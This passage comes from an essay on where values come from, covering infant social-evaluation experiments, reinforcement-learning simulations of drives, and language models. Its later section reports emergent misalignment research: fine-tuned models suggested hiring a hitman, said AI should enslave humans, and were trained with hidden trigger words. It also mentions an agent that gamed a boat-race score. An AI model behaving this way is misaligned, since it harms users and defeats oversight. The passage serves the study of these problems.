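Critics soon offered a simpler explanation. The climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper's push, and babies may like whichever character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations against each other and found that the climber's gaze mattered. Babies preferred the helper when the climber looked towards its goal, which suggests that their preference depended on understanding what the climber was trying to do. But Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice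 from Hamlin and still found that only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper.

The largest test came from ManyBabies, a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same experiment. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports results from 37 laboratories, which tested 1,018 babies aged between five and a half and ten and a half months and included 567 in the analysis. Just over 49 per cent chose the helper. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an object with no eyes or goal, and about 56 per cent of babies chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

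This is strong evidence that the original result is not a large, dependable effect in that task. It is weaker evidence against any early preference for helpers, because the laboratories had to exclude many babies and the hill scene may be harder to understand than other scenes.

Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used a different scene and measured looking instead of reaching. Babies at home watched over a video call as a toy bear dropped its ball. One rabbit always returned the ball, and another ran away with it. When both rabbits then appeared together, 22 of 24 babies looked longer at the helper, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6, though babies also look at things for reasons other than liking them. Woo and colleagues note that pooled estimates from published studies still show a preference for helpers. Such estimates can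 be too high if small studies with negative results go unpublished, so the ManyBabies result deserves more weight than Woo and colleagues give it.

Their other experiments offer a way to test how babies form such a preference. In one, a rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once, while a second rabbit always did the opposite of what the first usually did. Babies looked somewhat longer at the more helpful rabbit by one measure, but their preference was not reliable by another, with only 27 of 48 favouring it. In the next experiment, the first rabbit's inconsistent act came first, and babies showed no sign of a preference.

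A simple prediction-error rule implies a different pattern. Suppose a baby counts each helpful act as 1 and each unhelpful act as −1, starts at 0 and has a learning rate of 0.5. Four helpful acts followed by an unhelpful one give a rabbit a value of about −0.03, because the latest act counts most. One unhelpful act followed by four helpful ones gives it about 0.91, and five unhelpful acts give it about −0.97. The preference should therefore be much stronger when the inconsistent act comes first, but the babies showed no preference in that experiment. Inconsistent behaviour may confuse babies of this age, and experiments of this size can miss a modest preference. But if babies do judge helpers, this simple rule doesn't describe how they do it well.

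By 11 months a baby has received help thousands of times, so even a firm preference for helpers at that age would not show that the preference was inborn. Schultner and colleagues say that confirming their account would take intensive studies of how social information and rewards occur together in children's everyday lives. Such studies could also show whether a baby's interest in helpers depends on how much help that baby has received, and whether a child's wish for a friend's approval grows with the rewards the friendship brings or appears before there have been enough rewards to explain it.

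## Artificial learners as tests of simple and specialised designs

Researchers can remove one inborn reward from a simulated learner and see which values it acquires, which they can't do with a child. If the learner comes to value something, its design was sufficient for that, but a brain may get the same result in another way. The result also depends on what the programmer lets the learner sense and do. Simulations are therefore most useful for testing claims that a simple design can't work, and for finding out what such a design needs built in.

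### Rewards that differ from fitness

Natural selection favours whatever increases *fitness*, roughly the number of descendants an animal leaves. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested whether the best inborn reward is therefore one for the events that raise fitness directly. They defined the best reward function, for a given learner and range of worlds, as the one that leads to the highest average fitness when the learner spends its life learning from it.

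Their simulated animal lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner always had food and another had water, but the corners changed from one life to the next. The animal's fitness rose by 1 for each moment it wasn't hungry, and a meal kept hunger away for only one step. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst had a 10 per cent chance of returning at every step.

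The animal learned by Q-learning, a version of the prediction-error rule that stores a value for each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues kept this rule and tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. These were the numbers in the function that led to the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
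| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward function that rewarded only freedom from hunger did very poorly. Many functions did better than the best one based on fitness alone, and all of these better functions penalised thirst. The ideal penalty was only 0.04, the difference between the two numbers in the top row. Some functions made freedom from thirst so rewarding that the animal didn't eat often enough.

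The animal could eventually have learned to value water without the penalty, because drinking makes eating possible and Q-learning would have passed some of the value of food back to water. But the animal had only 75,000 steps to live, and the penalty gave it useful feedback before it had discovered the connection. An inborn reward can therefore help even when a general rule could learn the same thing without it, because the rule might take too long.

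A second experiment produced something like curiosity. The animal could open two boxes, which were empty for the first 10,000 steps. For the next 10,000, each closed box contained food, which escaped unless the animal ate it as soon as the box opened. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions, and the best one made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself. Animals with this reward opened boxes throughout the first half of their lives, when doing so didn't increase their fitness, and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Animals with a reward based on fitness only started learning about boxes then.

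In both experiments, the inborn reward captured what was the same in every life, such as the need for water, and the animal learned what varied, such as where the water was. A reward for approval could work the same way, because every child needs allies but no gene can specify which classmate will be one. The experiments support the evolutionary psychologists' claim that an animal needs more inborn rewards than the bare minimum, but not their claim that learning needs many specialised procedures, because Q-learning did all the learning.

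Singh and colleagues tested every reward function in a set they had chosen, rather than simulating evolution, and they gave the animal working sensors for hunger and thirst. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) uses a more realistic method, in which simulated animals that keep up their energy live longer and have more offspring, which inherit their rewards. Neither design addresses the harder problem of how an inborn reward could detect approval.

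### One learner against several

An animal with several needs can add up its rewards and learn from the total, or it can have a separate learner for each need and combine their outputs. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in a simulated animal with four needs. The level of each need started at 0.5, with a target of 5, and fell a little at every step. The animal could raise each level by visiting a different corner of a grid.

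The first design was a single neural network trained by Q-learning on one combined reward. The second was four smaller networks, each rewarded for meeting only one need. At every step, the animal added up the values the four networks gave each possible move, then made the move with the highest total. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable settings, so neither had an advantage in size.

The networks learned from *drive reduction*, meaning the drop in an animal's overall need after a move. If d is the distance of one need from its target, the drives were:

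drive for one need = d²

combined drive = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

If a move brings hunger from 4 units away from its target to 3, the hunger network receives a reward of 16 − 9 = 7. The single network's reward for the same move also depends on the other three needs.

The four-network animal reached stable levels sooner and needed much less deliberate exploration. Learners like these usually have to make random moves at first, or they may get stuck in the first tolerable habit they find. The single network did better the longer this random phase lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The four networks matched or beat the best single networks with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network's choices provided exploration for the others. When thirst is the most urgent need, the thirst network takes the animal to places that the hunger network would not have chosen, and the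 hunger network learns about them too.

Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one need at 20, a level neither design had encountered before. The four networks kept the other three needs near their targets, while the single network lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

The formula suggests that some of this failure came from how the researchers combined the rewards. A need stuck at 20 is 15 units from its target, and the formula raises that distance to the fourth power, giving over 50,000. If the researchers left the stuck need in the combined drive, bringing hunger from 4 units away to 3 would give the single network a reward of only about 0.39, even with the other two needs satisfied. Without the stuck need, the reward would be 7. A single learner whose rewards were added together would not have this problem, so the experiment is better evidence against this way of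 combining needs than against a single learner in general.

A fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that animals with separate learners also coped better as the number of needs grew and as their surroundings changed. The authors connect this with the old idea that a person consists of several selves.

Adding up the estimates of separate learners can give the wrong answer, however. Suppose a path to the left leads to a choice between 6 units of food and 6 of water, while a path to the right leads to 4 units of each. The hunger network values the left path at 6, which is right only if the animal then chooses food. The thirst network also values it at 6, which is right only if the animal chooses water. The total is 12 for the left path and 8 for the right, but the animal can make only one choice, so the left path is really worth 6. Mahajan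 and Seymour (2025) give a similar case in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, where adding the estimates gives two paths the same value although one is worth 4.5 and the other 3.5.

The four networks have the same structure, receive the same information about the world and learn by the same rule, and differ only in their reward. Cosmides and Tooby could cite them in support of specialised mechanisms, since each serves one need and together they beat the generalist. But the simulations support only specialised rewards and separate stores of value, and evolved modularity requires much more than that.

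### A store for each need

The value of food depends on hunger, and the standard prediction-error rule accounts poorly for this. In one experiment, rats learned that one lever meant sugar water and another meant unpleasantly salty water. Researchers then gave them drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. Under the standard rule, they should have avoided it until they had tasted the salt again and liked it.

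Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a small change to the rule. The brain keeps a separate value for each kind of reward and learns each one from its own prediction error:

error for need i = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

When the animal has to choose, it weights each stored value by its current need, m, and adds them up:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose place A is worth 8 in food and 2 in water, and place B is worth 1 in food and 9 in water. An animal that is only hungry has a weight of 1 for food and 0 for water, so A is worth 8 and B is worth 1. If the animal becomes thirsty instead of hungry, the weights swap, so A is worth 2 and B is worth 9. The animal immediately prefers B, without going anywhere or learning anything new.

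An animal with a single store has only the numbers 8 and 1, which it learned while hungry. With a learning rate of 0.5, each visit moves the old number halfway to the new reward:

| Design | Value of A | Value of B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either design, while hungry | 8 | 1 | A |
| Separate stores, as soon as thirst begins | 2 | 9 | B |
| Single store, as soon as thirst begins | 8 | 1 | A |
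| Single store, after one visit to each place | 5 | 5 | None |
| Single store, after two visits to each place | 3.5 | 7 | B |

The single store does even worse if the animal always goes to the place with the higher value. The thirsty animal keeps returning to A, whose value falls towards 2 and so stays above the 1 stored for B. It would find the water at B only if it sometimes explored at random.

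Millidge and colleagues tested the design in a simulated room of 36 squares with three objects, only one of which was valuable at a time. Each time the valuable object changed, the standard learner had to relearn its values from the beginning, whereas the learner with separate stores adapted quickly. A third learner, which stored how often it could expect to visit each square from every other square, also adapted quickly. This method can handle any change of reward, but it had to store 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, compared with 36 × 3 = 108 for the separate stores.

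The saving is possible only because the designer chose the three kinds of reward in advance. Millidge and colleagues explain the rats' behaviour by assuming that the animals can sense the salt they receive and have a hardwired store for it. A brain without such a store would have nothing to reweight when salt ran low. In their account, the rule for learning values is completely general, but the list of things worth tracking is inborn. The researchers expect the list to include food and water, and leave the rest to future experiments. They also found some support in recordings from one monkey, in which 7 of 19 dopamine neurons responded differently to juice and banana.

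Real animals don't seem to keep every store equally up to date. In one study, fish that first met a stimulus while hungry later chose it more often than an equally palatable one they had met when full. To account for this, Millidge and colleagues describe a second version of the model, in which the need also multiplies the prediction error, so the animal learns faster about things it needs. In this version, a hungry animal with no need for water would learn nothing about it, and both places would be worth 0 when the animal became thirsty. The instant switch therefore depends on the animal having learned about water while it mostly wanted food.

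Mahajan and Seymour point to a different weakness in the original version. Each store records what usually follows from the animal's current behaviour. If a corridor has food at one end and water at the other, a thirsty animal always turns towards the water, so the corridor's value in its food store gradually falls. When the animal gets hungry again, it underrates the corridor. Tying learning to need would reduce this problem, because an animal that isn't hungry would hardly change its food values. But the animal would also learn less about any new food it found while it wasn't hungry.

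Mahajan and Seymour's own solution is to penalise the learner for departing from its default behaviour, and to have it estimate future value as if its choices will stay slightly random. In their simulations, this keeps the stored values stable and lets the learner combine them without the error of the two paths. They propose that dopamine neurons in animals do something similar. Their account and Millidge's make different predictions about an animal whose priorities change often, so experimenters could test one against the other.

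### Caring about the cat

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a learner that, unlike these simulated animals, took account of others. The learner was a simulated robot sharing a small room with a cat that wandered at random. When they collided, their positions determined which one harmed the other. The robot received a reward of 1 for every step it survived and nothing for the cat's welfare.

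The robot first learned how good or bad each situation was for itself. It then imagined changing places with the cat and used its own values to estimate how good the situation was for the cat. It chose its moves using a weighted average:

value of a move = β × value for the robot + (1 − β) × estimated value for the cat

The researchers set β, the robot's selfishness. Suppose that knocking the cat over is worth 10 to the robot and 2 to the cat, and going round it is worth 8 to the robot and 9 to the cat. With β at 1, the robot compares 10 with 8 and knocks the cat over. With β at 0.5, it compares 6 with 8.5 and goes round. The robot's estimate of what is bad for the cat is the same in both cases, but it affects the robot's choice only when β is 0.5.

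Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but took longer to learn to survive, partly because a selfish robot that harmed the cat removed the only danger in the room.

This example bears on whether empathy arises without being built in. As Millidge argued, a learner can use its own experience of harm to estimate what is bad for somebody else. But Bussmann and colleagues had to program the robot by hand to imagine itself in the cat's place, and they gave it the cat's position when it couldn't see the cat. They also had to decide how much weight the estimate should get. This fits Byrnes's view that lasting kindness needs something extra to make another's feelings matter.

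The robot also illustrates the difference between *knowing* a value and *holding* it. A learner knows a value if it can predict what others will count as good or bad. It holds the value if that prediction guides its own choices, even when nobody rewards it. Byrnes described clever people without remorse, who knew what others considered honourable but didn't hold it as a value.

### Language models

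A *large language model* is a neural network that learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. Neither procedure is specific to morality. Yet when asked whether it is wrong to read a friend's diary, current models give a sensible answer, with the usual exceptions and reasons.

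The best evidence about how such models store values comes from experiments that made those values worse. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks. In each example, a user asked for help and the reply was code with a security flaw, without any warning or comment. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks, as the researchers had intended.

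The model also changed in ways unrelated to programming. It told a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman, and advised a bored user to try expired medicines. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this change *emergent misalignment*. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50 per cent for the later GPT-4.1 and close to 0 for weaker models.

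Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so extra training alone was not the cause. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not change when the user in the examples had asked for flaws, for instance to teach a class. Only the apparent reason for the insecure code differed, so Betley and colleagues suspect that the model responded to the intention behind the examples rather than to their content.

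In another experiment, the training examples were lists of numbers. To make them, the researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and asked it to continue number sequences, then deleted the instruction to be evil from the examples. The lists often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. A model trained on them also began to give misaligned answers, mostly when the questions were formatted like the lists.

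Other researchers have found the same effect with ordinary prose. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that one Qwen model gave misaligned answers 18 to 39 per cent of the time after training on narrow sets of bad advice, compared with 6 per cent after training on insecure code. The models trained on prose gave incoherent answers less than 1 per cent of the time, so a general loss of coherence doesn't explain the misaligned answers.

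One explanation is that a model learns to misbehave in general more easily than it learns to misbehave on one subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model could learn to confine its misbehaviour to the narrow subject only if the researchers added a penalty that discouraged wider changes. The general change fitted the training examples better and was more stable when the researchers disturbed the model.

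This means that the models had learned a great deal about human values. For training on careless code to lead a model to praise hitmen, the model must already represent what the two have in common, and nobody had given it that category. Betley and colleagues got the same effect in a *base model*, which had learned from text but had not yet been trained to behave well. So the category seems to come from the text, which supports the idea that a general learning rule can acquire detailed knowledge of what people think is good and bad.

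The experiments also show that this knowledge guarantees little about behaviour, since training on a few thousand examples was enough to change what the model did with it. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave harmful answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger word. It is hard to say that such a model holds a value in the usual sense.

On the other hand, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions before the extra training, and a value can be genuine even if someone can destroy it. An honest clerk who spends a year among embezzlers may become dishonest at home too. The spread from one subject to many might even mean that the model's values were connected, as people's often are. Betley and colleagues also found that models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so the change was not a complete reversal.

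Language models are weaker evidence about where human values come from. The people who wrote their training text got hungry, felt ashamed and wanted their friends to like them, and they wrote about these experiences at length. A model that learns to value fairness from this text has copied a value produced by whatever drives humans have. This doesn't show that a learner without those drives could have come to value fairness by living among objects, food and other learners. The network that reconstructed a preference for faces from brain scans had the same limitation, because the scans came from people who already had the preference.

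A defender of general learning could reply that children copy too. A six-year-old hears thousands of remarks about sharing and cheating, so she doesn't have to invent fairness any more than the model did. This reply accounts for how she knows what fairness is, but she could hear all these remarks and still not care about it. Something has to make her want to be the kind of person they praise. In the language model, the developers' training plays that role.

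### Would machines need richer rewards?

Chen and Macosko suggest that AI may be hard to align with human wishes partly because it lacks the many opposing drives of animals, a problem they call "architectural under-specification". Developers instead train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to adjust a language model.

A program that was supposed to win a boat race illustrates the danger of rewarding only one thing. Its reward was the game's score, and it learned to circle endlessly and collect power-ups, which scored more than finishing. Rewarding several different things might have reduced the advantage of circling.

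The best reply is that a machine can learn a rich set of values instead of having one built in. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that human values look hopelessly complicated only because people list them without their reasons. Most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom, and we can predict this about a stranger who has never met one, because we know the stranger values health. Most values serve more basic ones in this way, so a machine that knows the basic ones could work out the rest:

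value of an outcome = its value in itself + its impact on other outcomes

Suppose Miriam is deciding whether to be vaccinated against flu, and she counts having flu as −100 and not having it as 0. If the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 per cent to 5, her expected loss falls from 20 to 5, an impact of 15. If she counts a sore arm as −2, the vaccination is worth 13 to her. If she were already immune, the impact would be 0 and the vaccination would be worth −2. A machine that only watched her get vaccinated might conclude that she enjoys injections. That would confuse her reward with her value, and would give the wrong prediction if she became immune.

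This answers Chen and Macosko on one point. A machine doesn't need thousands of inborn drives to represent what people want, and a reward model trained on human judgements can be a large and detailed network. But de Font-Reaulx assumes that the machine's goal is to fulfil the human values it has inferred, and so doesn't explain how a machine that knows a value would come to hold it. Emergent misalignment suggests that the difference between knowing a value and holding it matters. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what the machine should do when a value depends on a mistaken belief, as when someone wants to smoke because they think it is harmless.

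Copying human drives into a machine has its own difficulties. In the simulations by Singh and colleagues, the best reward function depended on the learner and its world, and a thirst penalty of the wrong size was worse than none. Human drives suit a human learner in roughly the conditions our ancestors lived in. They might not produce human values if they were copied into a very different learner without the right strengths. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes inferring the brain's reward functions, but warns that a naive copy of the brain would also reproduce people's biases and their readiness to fight one another.

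None of the emergent misalignment experiments tested Chen and Macosko's claim, because none compared a model trained on many separate rewards with a model trained on one. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on a single score for how much people like its answers and the other on separate scores for qualities such as honesty, kindness and caution. They could then train both on the same 6,000 insecure programs. The animal with four networks kept its other needs in order when one went wrong, which gives some reason to expect the second model to change less. But its separate scores would have to stay active during the new training.
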